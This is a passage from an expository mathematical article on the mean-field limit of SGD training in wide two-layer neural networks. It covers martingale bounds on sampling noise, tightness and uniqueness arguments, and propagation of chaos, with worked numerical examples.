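$$\operatorname{Var}(m_k)=\frac1N\Big[v\,\rho^k+\frac{\alpha s^2}{2-\alpha/N}\,(1-\rho^k)\Big].$$

At $k=Nt$ and large $N$, $\rho^k$ is close to $e^{-2\alpha t}$, and therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(m_{Nt})\approx\frac{v\,e^{-2\alpha t}+\frac{\alpha s^2}{2}\big(1-e^{-2\alpha t}\big)}{N}.$$

The first term comes from the random initialization, which training gradually corrects. The second comes from the random sampling of training examples and grows towards $\alpha s^2/(2N)$.

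With $\alpha=s=v=t=1$ and 100 neurons, the exact mean is 0.634, the limit is 0.632, and the standard deviation is about 0.075. The systematic error is thus about forty times smaller than the typical random deviation of a single run. With 10,000 neurons, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0075.

The noise disappears because the effective step size $\varepsilon=\alpha/N$ shrinks as the number of neurons $N$ grows. Adding neurons without shrinking the step size would not remove the noise, since every neuron receives the same push $\zeta_k$. If $\varepsilon$ stayed at $0.1$, for example, the variance of $m_k$ would settle near $\varepsilon s^2/(2-\varepsilon)\approx0.05\,s^2$ at any width.

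The same formulas give the covariance between two neurons. Since all neurons shift together, it is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}(W^1_{Nt},W^2_{Nt})\approx\frac{1-e^{-2\alpha t}}{N}\Big(\frac{\alpha s^2}{2}-v\Big).$$

For 100 neurons and the values above, this is about −0.0043, while each neuron has a variance close to 1. Any two neurons are nearly independent, as propagation of chaos implies. But the slight negative correlations across all 4,950 pairs together reduce the variance of the mean from 0.01, its value for independent neurons, to 0.0057.

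## How is the noise from random samples bounded?

In the example just solved by hand, each training example pushed all neurons by the same random amount, and the variance this caused in their mean still fell like $1/N$. The general proof reaches the same rate without solving anything. It needs only the size of the running sum

$$M^N_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor Nt\rfloor-1}M_k,\qquad M_k=\frac\alpha N\Big(Q(x_k,y_k;\nu^N_k)-\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q(x,y;\nu^N_k)\big]\Big).$$

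As before, $M_k$ is the part of step $k$ that depends on which sample is drawn. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, and Descours and colleagues, bound the sum of the $M_k$ in the same way, under somewhat different assumptions.

### The variance of the sum

Write $\mathcal F_k$ for everything known just before step $k$, namely the starting parameters and the examples from steps $0$ to $k-1$. This information determines $\nu^N_k$ but says nothing about $(x_k,y_k)$. Given $\mathcal F_k$, then, the measure $\nu_k^N$ is fixed and the new example is still a fresh draw from $\pi$. The conditional expectation of $Q(x_k,y_k;\nu_k^N)$ is exactly the term that $M_k$ subtracts, so

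$$\mathbb E[M_k\mid\mathcal F_k]=0.$$

Now take two steps $j<k$. By the time of step $k$, the value of $M_j$ is known, so it comes out of the conditional expectation:

$$\mathbb E[M_jM_k]=\mathbb E\big[M_j\,\mathbb E[M_k\mid\mathcal F_k]\big]=\mathbb E[M_j\cdot0]=0.$$

The increments are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. In the hand-solved example, the test function $f(w)=w^2$ gives $M_k=\frac{2\alpha}N m_k\zeta_k$, where $m_k$ is the current mean weight and depends on all the earlier label noise. Past noise therefore affects the likely size of the next increment, but its expected value stays at zero.

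For the size of a single increment, suppose that $|\sigma_*|\le S$, that the gradient of $\sigma_*$ is never longer than $G$, and that the slope of $f$ never exceeds $F$. Then $|Q|\le(|y|+S)FG$. Since a variance is at most the corresponding second moment,

$$\mathbb E[M_k^2\mid\mathcal F_k]=\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\operatorname{Var}_\pi(Q)\le\frac C{N^2},\qquad C=\alpha^2F^2G^2\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(|y|+S)^2\big].$$

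Here the labels need only a finite second moment. The two papers assume weaker conditions on the network or the test function. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos train an output weight $c$, which multiplies the gradient, and Descours and colleagues let $f$ grow like a power of $\|w\|$. In both cases $C$ also contains moments of the neurons' parameters, which the next section bounds.

Squaring the sum produces one term $M_k^2$ for each step and a cross term for each pair of steps. The cross terms have mean zero, which leaves

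$$\mathbb E\big[(M^N_t)^2\big]=\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor Nt\rfloor-1}\mathbb E[M_k^2]\le\lfloor Nt\rfloor\,\frac C{N^2}\le\frac{Ct}N.$$

With $C=1$ and $t=1$, the root-mean-square size of the accumulated noise is at most 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000.

$M^N_t$ is the noise that enters training, which can differ from the error that results. In the hand-solved example with $f(w)=w$, the variance of $M^N_t$ is about $\alpha^2s^2t/N$ and grows throughout training. The sampling part of the variance of the mean weight levels off at $\alpha s^2/(2N)$, because the drift keeps pulling the mean back towards 1. For 100 neurons and $\alpha=s=t=1$, $M^N_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the resulting error in the mean weight has a standard deviation of only about 0.066. In other networks the drift may amplify the noise, so bounding $M^N_t$ is not enough for the full proof.

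### From one time to the whole path

The bound $Ct/N$ holds at any single time chosen in advance, but convergence of the path requires $M^N_t$ to be small at every time up to $T$ in the same run. Since the process is constant between steps, there are about $NT$ values to control. Bounding each value separately and adding the probabilities is not enough. By Chebyshev's inequality, a mean-zero quantity exceeds $\delta$ in absolute value with probability at most its variance divided by $\delta^2$. This gives a bound of at most $CT/(N\delta^2)$ for each value, and adding $NT$ such bounds gives $CT^2/\delta^2$, which does not shrink as $N$ grows.

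Doob's maximal inequality avoids this loss:

$$\mathbb P\Big(\sup_{0\le t\le T}|M^N_t|\ge\delta\Big)\le\frac{\mathbb E[(M^N_T)^2]}{\delta^2}\le\frac{CT}{N\delta^2}.$$

Chebyshev's inequality gives the same right-hand side for the final time alone, so controlling the whole interval does not weaken the bound. Consider the first step at which $|M^N|$ reaches $\delta$. All later increments have mean zero given the past. Given the history up to that step, the expected value of $(M_T^N)^2$ is therefore the square already reached plus the variance of the remaining increments, so it is at least $\delta^2$. The overall mean of $(M_T^N)^2$ is then at least $\delta^2$ times the probability that $|M^N|$ reaches $\delta$ by time $T$, and dividing by $\delta^2$ gives the inequality.

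With $C=T=1$ and 10,000 neurons, the noise has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 0.1 at any point in the run. A second form of Doob's inequality bounds the mean square of the largest value:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{0\le t\le T}(M_t^N)^2\Big]\le4\,\mathbb E\big[(M_T^N)^2\big]\le\frac{4CT}N.$$

Descours and colleagues do not use it everywhere. For the compactness part of their proof, which has to rule out that the distribution of neurons spreads without limit, they make do with convexity. The square of a sum of $n$ numbers is at most $n$ times the sum of their squares, so

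$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{0\le t\le T}(M_t^N)^2\Big]\le\lfloor NT\rfloor\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor NT\rfloor-1}\mathbb E[M_k^2]\le CT^2.$$

The convexity bound is worse by a factor of order $N$ because it ignores the signs of the increments and would hold even if they all pointed the same way. It is enough for compactness, since the drift also adds up to order one and the argument only requires everything to stay bounded, but it cannot show that the noise vanishes. In their central limit theorem, they multiply the deviations by $\sqrt N$, and the convexity bound would then allow a mean square of order $N$. They use Doob's inequality there instead, which keeps the mean square bounded.

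### Shared noise and separate noise

Averaging over neurons does not remove noise that they all share. To see how much this matters, let $r^i$ be the mean-zero part of the change in $f(W^i)$ at a given step. Its contribution to the average of $f$ has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Nr^i\Big)=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^N\operatorname{Cov}(r^i,r^j).$$

Each $r^i$ is of order $1/N$, so each covariance can be of order $1/N^2$. In SGD all the $r^i$ come from the same example, so in general all $N^2$ pairs contribute, and the variance of the average is of order $1/N^2$, the same order as for one neuron. If the neurons had independent noise of the same size, only the $N$ terms with $i=j$ would remain, and the variance would be of order $1/N^3$.

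For some test functions $f$, the changes caused by one training example mostly cancel across neurons. Suppose the neurons are $c\tanh(w\cdot x)$, with input weights initially symmetric around zero, and $f$ returns the output weight $c$. One example then raises $c$ in about half the neurons and lowers it in the other half, so the mean output weight hardly changes at first. But the changes don't cancel in the prediction at the sampled input, because every neuron's output there shifts in the direction that reduces the error. A general bound therefore cannot rely on cancellation between neurons.

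The algorithm studied by Descours and colleagues contains both kinds of noise. At every step it also adds a random vector $\omega^i_k/N^\beta$ to neuron $i$, where the $\omega^i_k$ are standard Gaussian and independent across neurons and steps. To first order, this changes the average of $f$ by

$$\frac1{N^{1+\beta}}\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla f(W^i_k)\cdot\omega^i_k.$$

Given the past, the $N$ terms are independent with mean zero, so the variance of this change is of order $N\cdot N^{-2-2\beta}=N^{-1-2\beta}$. Changes at different steps are again uncorrelated, so their sum over about $NT$ steps has variance of order $N^{-2\beta}$.

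With $\beta=1$, the added noise moves each neuron about as far as the SGD step does. But at width 10,000, the accumulated sampling noise in the average is of order 0.01, while the accumulated added noise is of order 0.0001. Both average out over steps, but only the added noise also averages out over neurons.

### The four errors side by side

Besides the martingale, the previous section dropped a Taylor remainder and a leftover piece of the time integral. A lemma of Descours and colleagues bounds both of these terms and the two kinds of noise for any $\beta\ge\frac12$. The table omits constants and gives mean absolute values for the first two rows and root mean squares for the two martingales.

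| Error term | Origin | Size in one step | Size up to a fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor remainder | curvature of $f$ along each neuron's move | $N^{-2}+N^{-2\beta}$ | $N^{-1}+N^{1-2\beta}$ |
| Time rounding | the part of the integral after the last completed step | occurs only once | $N^{-1}$ |
| Sampling martingale | one random example, shared by all neurons | $N^{-1}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Added-noise martingale | separate noise for each neuron | $N^{-1/2-\beta}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ |

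Going from the third column to the fourth multiplies the remainder by $N$, the number of steps, but the martingales only by $\sqrt N$. When $\beta=1$, the sampling martingale is the largest entry in both columns. At width 10,000, its total is of order 0.01, while the other three totals are of order 0.0001. The random starting positions add another error of order $N^{-1/2}$, by the ordinary law of large numbers.

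The added noise appears in two rows. Its first-order effect is as likely to raise the average of $f$ as to lower it, so it largely cancels. Its second-order effect is quadratic in the noise, and squares have a positive mean, so it accumulates like a drift. This produces the term $N^{1-2\beta}$, which does not vanish at $\beta=\frac12$. A later section covers how small $\beta$ can be.

The lemma treats each time separately, but Doob's inequality extends the bounds in both martingale rows to the whole interval at the same rates. Extending the time-rounding bound weakens it slightly when $f$ may grow with $\|w\|$, because the bound then depends on the largest parameters over the whole run. Descours and colleagues obtain order $N^{-3/4}$ in root mean square instead of $N^{-1}$, which is still smaller than the sampling noise.

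### Larger batches

Suppose each step averages the gradient over a mini-batch of $B$ fresh examples. The increment becomes

$$M_k=\frac\alpha N\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^BQ(x_k^b,y_k^b;\nu_k^N)-\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q(x,y;\nu_k^N)\big]\Big).$$

Given the past, this is the deviation of an average of $B$ independent draws from its expectation, so the variance is $B$ times smaller:

$$\mathbb E[M_k^2\mid\mathcal F_k]=\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2B}\operatorname{Var}_\pi(Q)\le\frac C{N^2B},\qquad\mathbb E\big[(M_t^N)^2\big]\le\frac{Ct}{NB}.$$

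A batch of 100 examples reduces the typical size of the sampling noise by a factor of 10. With batch size $B$, training up to time $t$ takes $NBt$ examples instead of $Nt$. If $B=N$, the variance per step is of order $1/N^3$, the same order as if each neuron were trained on its own example.

The lemma behind the table lacks the factor $1/B$ because its proof bounds the sampled update and the expected update separately. Their difference goes to zero as the batch grows, but neither update does on its own. The factor does appear in the covariance of the Gaussian limit, which a later section describes.

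Descours and colleagues also allow the batch size $B$ to be random, provided it is independent of the examples in the batch. The variance is then $\mathbb E[1/B]$ times its value for single examples, and this factor is at least $1/\mathbb E[B]$. If half the batches contain 1 example and half contain 19, the mean size is 10, but the variance falls only to 53% of its single-example value, compared with 10% for constant batches of 10.

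Larger batches do not reduce the randomness of the starting parameters. In the hand-solved example, batches of size $B$ change $s^2$ to $s^2/B$ in the variance of the mean weight but do not change the term with $v$. For 100 neurons and $\alpha=s=v=t=1$, the standard deviation falls from 0.075 with single examples to 0.042 with batches of 10, and would still be 0.037 with infinitely large batches.

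In experiments by Descours and colleagues, the total variance across trained networks fell as the batch size grew. They trained 1,000 networks of 800 neurons each, from independent starts, to distinguish two Gaussians of different spread in 40 dimensions. After 1,000 steps, they computed the average length of the neurons' parameter vectors in each network and measured how much it varied across networks. The variance also fell with batch size in a test on MNIST with 10,000 neurons and 3,000 steps, where they measured the mean of the output weights for one digit. The MNIST networks used rectified linear units and a softmax output, so the theorem does not cover them.

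### From mean squares to small probabilities

The failure probability $CT/(N\delta^2)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, which is enough for convergence in probability. But it decreases only as $1/N$, which matters when one wants to control many quantities at once, such as the noise in each of the $N$ neurons.

If the increments are bounded, a much stronger statement is available. Suppose $|M_k|\le b$ for every $k$. A mean-zero variable with this bound satisfies

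$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda M_k}\mid\mathcal F_k\big]\le e^{\lambda^2b^2/2}$$

for every $\lambda$. Conditioning on one step after another multiplies these bounds, so the sum of $n$ increments has $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda\sum M_k}]\le e^{n\lambda^2b^2/2}$. Markov's inequality then bounds the chance that the sum reaches $\delta$ by $e^{-\lambda\delta+n\lambda^2b^2/2}$, and the best choice is $\lambda=\delta/(nb^2)$. The same argument for negative values doubles the probability, and Doob's inequality extends it to the maximum over all steps. The result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality:

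$$\mathbb P\Big(\max_{m\le n}\Big|\sum_{k<m}M_k\Big|\ge\delta\Big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{\delta^2}{2nb^2}\Big).$$

With $n=NT$ and $b=c/N$, the right-hand side is $2\exp(-N\delta^2/(2c^2T))$, which decays exponentially in $N$. For $N=10{,}000$, $c=T=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the mean-square bound with $C=1$ bounds the failure probability by 4%, and Azuma–Hoeffding bounds it by less than one in 100,000.

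This argument requires $Q$ itself to be bounded, so the labels, the neuron outputs, their gradients and the slope of $f$ must all stay below fixed constants. The mean-square argument needed only a finite second moment of the labels. The proof uses boundedness only to control the exponential moment, so it also works under the slightly weaker assumption that the increments are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails fall off at least as fast as those of a Gaussian.

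Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, use this version to control the noise in every neuron separately. They assume bounded labels, a bounded activation function and sub-Gaussian gradients. A neuron $\tanh(w\cdot x)$ with Gaussian inputs qualifies, even though its gradient is unbounded. Let $A_i$ be the largest length, over all steps up to time $T$, of the accumulated sampling noise in neuron $i$'s parameter vector. If the output weights are fixed and each neuron has $D$ trainable parameters, then

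$$\mathbb P\Big(\max_{i\le N}A_i\ge K\sqrt{T\varepsilon}\,\big(\sqrt{D+\log N}+z\big)\Big)\le e^{-z^2}$$

for a constant $K$ that does not depend on $N$ or $D$. The factor $\sqrt{T\varepsilon}$ comes from the same count as before: there are $T/\varepsilon$ steps, and each contributes a variance of order $\varepsilon^2$. The $D$ is there because noise in $D$ coordinates adds up to a longer vector.

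Making the bound hold for all $N$ neurons at once adds only the $\log N$ under the root. For neurons with $D=784$ parameters at width 10,000, $\log N$ is about 9, which is small compared with $D$. Chebyshev's inequality would be too weak here because, with $\varepsilon=1/N$, it bounds the failure probability of one neuron by a multiple of $DT/(N\delta^2)$. Summing over $N$ neurons cancels the $N$ in the denominator, so the total bound does not shrink as the width grows.

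If SGD also trains the output weights, these weights multiply the gradients, so the increments are bounded only while the weights are. In this case, the 2019 theorem of Mei and colleagues also requires the step size to be below a threshold that shrinks like $e^{-K_0T^3}$ for some constant $K_0$.

Azuma–Hoeffding can be wasteful when large increments are possible but rare. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $Q$ equals $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 0.5% each and is otherwise zero, perhaps because the network already handles 99% of examples perfectly. At width 10,000 and $T=1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. For a deviation of 0.005, Azuma–Hoeffding gives a bound above 1, which is no information, because it treats every increment as if it could have the maximal size. Freedman's inequality also takes the variances into account. If the increments are at most $b$ in absolute value and their conditional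 variances always add up to at most $V$, then

$$\mathbb P\Big(\max_{m\le n}\Big|\sum_{k<m}M_k\Big|\ge\delta\Big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{\delta^2}{2(V+b\delta/3)}\Big).$$

Here $V=10^{-6}$ and $b=10^{-4}$, and the bound is about 0.00004. The mean-square bound gives 0.04.

For labels with heavy tails, no inequality can deliver exponentially small probabilities. An example whose label is of order $N\delta$ can move the average of $f$ by about $\delta$ in one step. Suppose the chance of a label larger than $u$ falls like $u^{-5}$, which leaves the fourth moment finite, as Sirignano and Spiliopoulos require. Among $NT$ examples, the chance of at least one label of that size is roughly $NT(N\delta)^{-5}=TN^{-4}\delta^{-5}$, a power of $N$. Fourth moments still suffice to keep any single example from showing up in the limit. Descours and colleagues show that $\mathbb E[M_k^4]$ is at most of order $N^{-4}$,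 and therefore

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{k<NT}M_k^2\Big]\le\Big(\sum_{k<NT}\mathbb E[M_k^4]\Big)^{1/2}\le C'N^{-3/2}$$

for some constant $C'$. The largest increment of the whole run is thus at most of order $N^{-3/4}$ in root mean square, compared with $N^{-1/2}$ for the accumulated noise.

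## How is convergence of the whole training path proved?

The path $\mu^N$ satisfies the limit equation up to an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, but this alone does not put $\mu^N$ close to $\bar\mu$. For example, the ordinary differential equation $u'=2\sqrt u$ with $u(0)=0$ has the solutions $u(t)=0$ and $u(t)=t^2$. Changing the starting value to $1/N$ gives the solution $(t+1/\sqrt N)^2$, which exceeds 1 at $t=1$ however large $N$ is. A disturbance that vanishes as $N$ grows can therefore move the solution a fixed distance away from zero.

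Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, like Descours and colleagues, get around this with a method that *Chaoticity for multi-class systems and exchangeability within classes* (2007) credits to Sznitman and calls "compactness-uniqueness". The logic is the same as for sequences of numbers. If a sequence is bounded and every convergent subsequence has the limit 5, then the whole sequence converges to 5. This can fail if the sequence is unbounded. In the sequence 1, 0, 3, 0, 5, 0, …, every convergent subsequence tends to 0, but the whole sequence does not converge.

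For random paths of distributions, tightness replaces boundedness. The paths $\mu^N$ are tight if, for every $\eta>0$, a single compact set of paths contains $\mu^N$ with probability at least $1-\eta$ at every width. By Prokhorov's theorem (also used in Gottlieb's 1998 doctoral thesis, *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos*), every subsequence then has a further subsequence that converges in distribution. It remains to show that all these limits solve the same equation and that the equation has only one solution.

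### Keeping the weights bounded

Compactness fails if neurons can escape to infinity, so the proof starts with the size of the weights. Take neurons $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ and let $S$ be a bound on both $|\sigma|$ and $|\sigma'|$. The network's output is then at most $S$ times the mean absolute output weight, and the SGD update gives

$$|c^i_{k+1}|\le|c^i_k|+\frac{\alpha S}N\big(|y_k|+S\,m_k\big),\qquad m_k=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N|c^j_k|.$$

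Averaging over the neurons turns this into an inequality for $m_k$ alone:

$$m_{k+1}\le r\,m_k+\frac{\alpha S}N|y_k|,\qquad r=1+\frac{\alpha S^2}N.$$

By induction,

$$m_k\le r^k\Big(m_0+\frac{\alpha S}N\sum_{j<k}|y_j|\Big).$$

This is clear for $k=0$. If it holds for $k$, multiplying by $r$ raises the power to $r^{k+1}$, and since $r^{k+1}\ge1$, the new label term can be included in the bracket as well.

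For $k\le NT$ the factor $r^k$ is at most $e^{\alpha S^2T}$, so

$$\mathbb E[m_k]\le e^{\alpha S^2T}\big(\mathbb E|c_0|+\alpha ST\,\mathbb E|y|\big),$$

and the width has dropped out. With $\alpha=S=\mathbb E|c_0|=\mathbb E|y|=1$, the bound is about 5.4 at $T=1$. At $T=10$ it is about 242,000, which is still finite, and finiteness is all the argument needs.

The bound on the mean also controls each neuron. Adding up the first inequality over the steps shows that $|c^i|$ can grow by at most

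$$A=\frac{\alpha S}N\sum_{j<NT}\big(|y_j|+S\,m_j\big),$$

which is the same number for every neuron. Since the labels have finite fourth moments, so does $A$, and therefore $\mathbb E|c^i_k|^4$ stays below a constant that does not depend on $N$, $i$ or $k$.

The input weights are easier. One step lengthens $w^i$ by at most

$$\frac{\alpha S}N\big(|y_k|+S\,m_k\big)\,|c^i_k|\,\|x_k\|.$$

This expression does not contain the length of $w^i$, so no second Grönwall argument is needed. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos bound the products by sums of powers, using inequalities such as $|y|\,|c|\,\|x\|\le\frac12|y|^2+\frac14|c|^4+\frac14\|x\|^4$, and then bound each power separately.

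Descours and colleagues assume that $\sigma_*$ and its gradient are bounded, so a step moves a neuron by at most a constant times $(|y_k|+1)/N$, regardless of where the neuron is or how large the others are. Over $NT$ steps, this adds up to a distance that grows only linearly in $T$, so they don't need a Grönwall argument. Their added noise contributes a sum of up to $NT$ independent Gaussian vectors of size $N^{-\beta}$, which is of order $N^{1/2-\beta}$ and stays bounded for $\beta\ge\frac12$.

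### Tightness

Let $C$ be the bound on $\mathbb E[|c^i_k|+\|w^i_k\|]$. By Markov's inequality, the expected share of neurons farther than $L$ from the origin is at most $C/L$. To obtain a compact set of distributions, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos control this share at infinitely many radii at once. Their set consists of the distributions that, for every $j\ge1$, put a mass of at most $1/\sqrt{L+j}$ beyond the radius $(L+j)^2$. The probability that $\mu^N_t$ violates the $j$-th condition is at most

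$$\frac{C/(L+j)^2}{1/\sqrt{L+j}}=\frac C{(L+j)^{3/2}},$$

and these probabilities sum to at most $2C/\sqrt L$. A large $L$ makes the total as small as desired.

Convergence in a Wasserstein distance requires more. A bound on the first moment does not give compactness in $\mathcal W_1$, because in the earlier example of one stray neuron at $N$ and all others at 0, the first moment equals 1 at every width. The second moment equals $N$, so a bound on it would exclude the example. In general, a bound on a moment of some order above $\gamma$ gives compactness in $\mathcal W_\gamma$, and Descours and colleagues prove such a bound for the moment's largest value over $[0,T]$.

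It is not enough for the distributions to stay in a compact set, since the path could still oscillate ever faster. The functions $\sin(Nt)$ all take values between −1 and 1, yet no subsequence of them converges as paths. SGD cannot behave like this. Between times $s$ and $t$ it makes at most $N(t-s)+1$ steps, and each step moves a neuron by order $1/N$ on average. For a test function $f$ with bounded slope,

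$$\mathbb E\big|\langle f,\mu^N_t\rangle-\langle f,\mu^N_s\rangle\big|\le C'(t-s)+\frac{C'}N.$$

The last term allows for the jump at a single step. This estimate and the control of the mass at each time together imply tightness by standard criteria for Skorokhod space.

Descours and colleagues also check that the limits have no jumps, because their uniqueness proof applies only to continuous paths. Without added noise, the expected size of the largest jump up to time $T$, measured in $\mathcal W_1$, is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$. To show this, they bound the largest jump by the square root of the sum of the squared jumps, which has about $NT$ terms of order $N^{-2}$.

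### Every limit solves the equation

Suppose that a subsequence of $\mu^N$ converges in distribution to some path $\mu^*$, which may still be random. For a test function $f$ and a time $t$, the residual of a path $m$ is

$$\Lambda(m)=\Big|\langle f,m_t\rangle-\langle f,\mu_0\rangle-\alpha\int_0^t\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q(x,y;m_s)\big]\,ds\Big|.$$

A path solves the limit equation exactly when its residual is zero for every $f$ and $t$. For $\mu^N$, the residual consists of the random deviation of the starting distribution, the sampling martingale and smaller terms. Hence $\mathbb E[\Lambda(\mu^N)]\le C/\sqrt N$. The noise that Descours and colleagues add to training contributes further terms, which also vanish as $N\to\infty$ when $\beta>\frac12$.

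To conclude that $\Lambda(\mu^*)=0$, one needs $\Lambda$ to be continuous, so that the residuals of converging paths converge to the residual of their limit. Continuity can fail because convergence in Skorokhod space does not imply convergence at a time where the limit jumps. But a path can jump at only countably many times, so one can prove the equation at all other times and extend it to the jump times by right-continuity.

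The more serious problem is that the output $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ is unbounded in $c$, while weak convergence covers only averages of bounded functions. If one neuron has $c=N$ and all others have $c=0$, it contributes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to the prediction at every width, but the prediction computed from the weak limit of the empirical measures is zero. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos address this in one sentence citing their moment bounds, and the detail is not hard to supply. Cutting off the output weights at $\pm R$ changes the expected prediction by at most $S\,\mathbb E[c^2]/R$, which is small for large $R$, uniformly in the width. The cut-off function is bounded, so weak convergence applies to it.

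The proof must also get from "for each $f$, with probability one" to "with probability one, for all $f$", which is not automatic because there are uncountably many test functions. Descours and colleagues do this by placing the test functions in a Hilbert space with a countable dense subset. The norm of this space gives less weight to the values of $f$ far from the origin. The weight must decay fast enough for bounded functions to have finite norm, which requires $\gamma>D/2$ when each neuron has $D$ parameters.

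Identifying the limit can be the hardest part when the interaction between particles is singular. *Entropy on the path space and application to singular diffusions* (2024) mentions two works on the Keller–Segel model of cells that attract one another. Both prove tightness but only partially identify the possible limits.

### The equation has only one solution

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove uniqueness with the guessing procedure described earlier. Let $H(m)$ be the distribution of the trajectories that neurons follow in the field of a guessed path $m$. Solutions are the fixed points of $H$.

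Take two guesses $m^1$ and $m^2$, and release a neuron from the same starting point $(c_0,w_0)$ in each of the two fields. Let $D_t$ be a Wasserstein distance between the guesses up to time $t$, based on the largest gap along each pair of trajectories. The two copies of the neuron drift apart for two reasons: the fields differ, and once the copies have separated, they feel different forces even within the same field. Grönwall's inequality bounds the largest gap between them up to time $t$ by

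$$C\,t\,(1+|c_0|)\,e^{Ct(1+|c_0|)}\,D_t(m^1,m^2).$$

The exponent contains $|c_0|$ because the gradient of $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ with respect to $w$ is $c\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$. A neuron with $c=100$ moves its input weights 100 times as fast as one with $c=1$, and small differences between its two copies can grow at a correspondingly higher rate. Averaging over all neurons requires $\mathbb E\,e^{q|c_0|}$ to be finite for some $q>0$, and this is the purpose of the exponential moment in the theorem. The result is

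$$D_t\big(H(m^1),H(m^2)\big)\le C't\,\big(\mathbb E\,e^{C''t|c_0|}\big)^{1/8}D_t(m^1,m^2).$$

For a short enough time $T_0$, the expectation is finite and the factor in front of $D_t$ is below 1. The distance between any two fixed points must then be zero, so the solution is unique up to $T_0$. Output weights grow by at most a constant up to time $T$, so the exponential moment remains finite and the argument can be repeated on later intervals of the same length $T_0$.

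With bounded neurons, Descours and colleagues can argue more directly. The velocity of a neuron at $w$ is $V[\mu](w)=-\alpha\nabla\Psi(w;\mu)$, and it satisfies

$$|V[\mu](w)-V[\mu](w')|\le\ell\,|w-w'|,\qquad|V[\mu](w)-V[\nu](w)|\le\ell'\,\mathcal W_1(\mu,\nu)$$

for constants $\ell$ and $\ell'$. Since the velocities are regular, a standard theorem says that any solution of the measure equation moves its starting distribution along the trajectories of its own velocity field. For two solutions $\mu^1$ and $\mu^2$ with the same start, this leads to

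$$\mathcal W_1(\mu^1_t,\mu^2_t)\le\frac{e^{\ell t}-1}\ell\,\ell'\,\sup_{s\le t}\mathcal W_1(\mu^1_s,\mu^2_s).$$

For small $t$ the factor in front of the supremum is below 1, so the distance must be zero, and we can restart the argument as before. The constant $\ell'$ does not depend on $w$. This fails if the output weight $c$ is trained freely, because the same change in the prediction error can then have an arbitrarily large effect on neurons with large $c$.

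The equation $u'=2\sqrt u$ has no such constant because the slope of $2\sqrt u$ becomes infinite at zero, which allows a second solution to separate from the first.

### From subsequences to convergence in probability

Every subsequence of $\mu^N$ now has a further subsequence that converges in distribution to the same path $\bar\mu$, so the whole sequence converges to $\bar\mu$ too. This limit is deterministic because the starting distribution $\mu_0$ is fixed and the solution starting from it is unique.

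Convergence in distribution is usually weaker than convergence in probability, but not when the limit is deterministic. Let $d$ be the distance between paths. The function $\min(d(\mu,\bar\mu),1)$ is bounded and continuous in $\mu$, so its expectation at $\mu=\mu^N$ converges to its value at $\bar\mu$, which is zero. For $\delta\le1$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\mathbb P\big(d(\mu^N,\bar\mu)\ge\delta\big)\le\frac1\delta\,\mathbb E\big[\min(d(\mu^N,\bar\mu),1)\big]\to0.$$

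### Independence from exchangeability

Since labels do not matter, the neurons are exchangeable: permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The earlier calculation for two neurons extends to any fixed number $r$. Multiply out $\langle f_1,\nu^N\rangle\cdots\langle f_r,\nu^N\rangle$. Of the $N^r$ terms, a fraction of at most $r(r-1)/(2N)$ uses some neuron twice. By exchangeability, all the other terms have the same expectation. If each $|f_j|$ is at most 1, it follows that

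$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[f_1(W^1)\cdots f_r(W^r)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\langle f_1,\nu^N\rangle\cdots\langle f_r,\nu^N\rangle\big]\Big|\le\frac{r(r-1)}N.$$

The averages in the second expectation converge to constants, so this expectation tends to $\prod_j\langle f_j,\bar\mu_t\rangle$, as propagation of chaos requires. With 10,000 neurons in total, the right-hand side is 0.009 for 10 neurons but 0.99 for 100, which is too large to be of much use.

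Exchangeability alone would not be enough. Suppose a single coin toss puts all neurons at −1 or all at +1. They are exchangeable, but neurons 3 and 7 always agree, and the empirical measure has a random limit. Conversely, if pairs of neurons become independent, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\langle f,\nu^N\rangle=\frac1N\operatorname{Var}f(W^1)+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(W^1),f(W^2)\big)\to0,$$

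and the limit is deterministic. Gottlieb gives a detailed proof of the general equivalence, a theorem of Sznitman and Tanaka. It holds for exchangeable systems of all kinds. *Derivation of wealth distributions from biased exchange of money* (2021) applies it to agents who trade money at random.

Gottlieb also distinguishes two meanings of propagation of chaos. The weaker one requires particles to start exactly independent, as in the theorem for SGD. The stronger one allows any start in which each fixed-size group of particles becomes independent as $N$ grows. In Gottlieb's example, particles sit at 0 or 1. If all are at 0, they stay there, and otherwise all move to 1. Propagation of chaos holds when the particles start independently, but it can fail under the more general starts. If a coin toss decides whether all particles start at 0 or one of them starts at 1, small groups are nearly independent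 at first, but the toss later determines every particle's position. A single neuron in SGD cannot have this effect because its influence is only of order $1/N$. The compactness proof uses initial independence only to obtain exchangeability and the convergence of $\mu^N_0$ to $\mu_0$, so it also covers the more general starts if they satisfy the same moment bounds.

### What the assumptions are for

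The two versions of the theorem divide the work differently.

| Step | Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | Descours and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded weights | bounded $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, Grönwall's inequality | bounded gradient of $\sigma_*$, no feedback |
| Tightness | first moments of the weights | moments of order above $\gamma$ |
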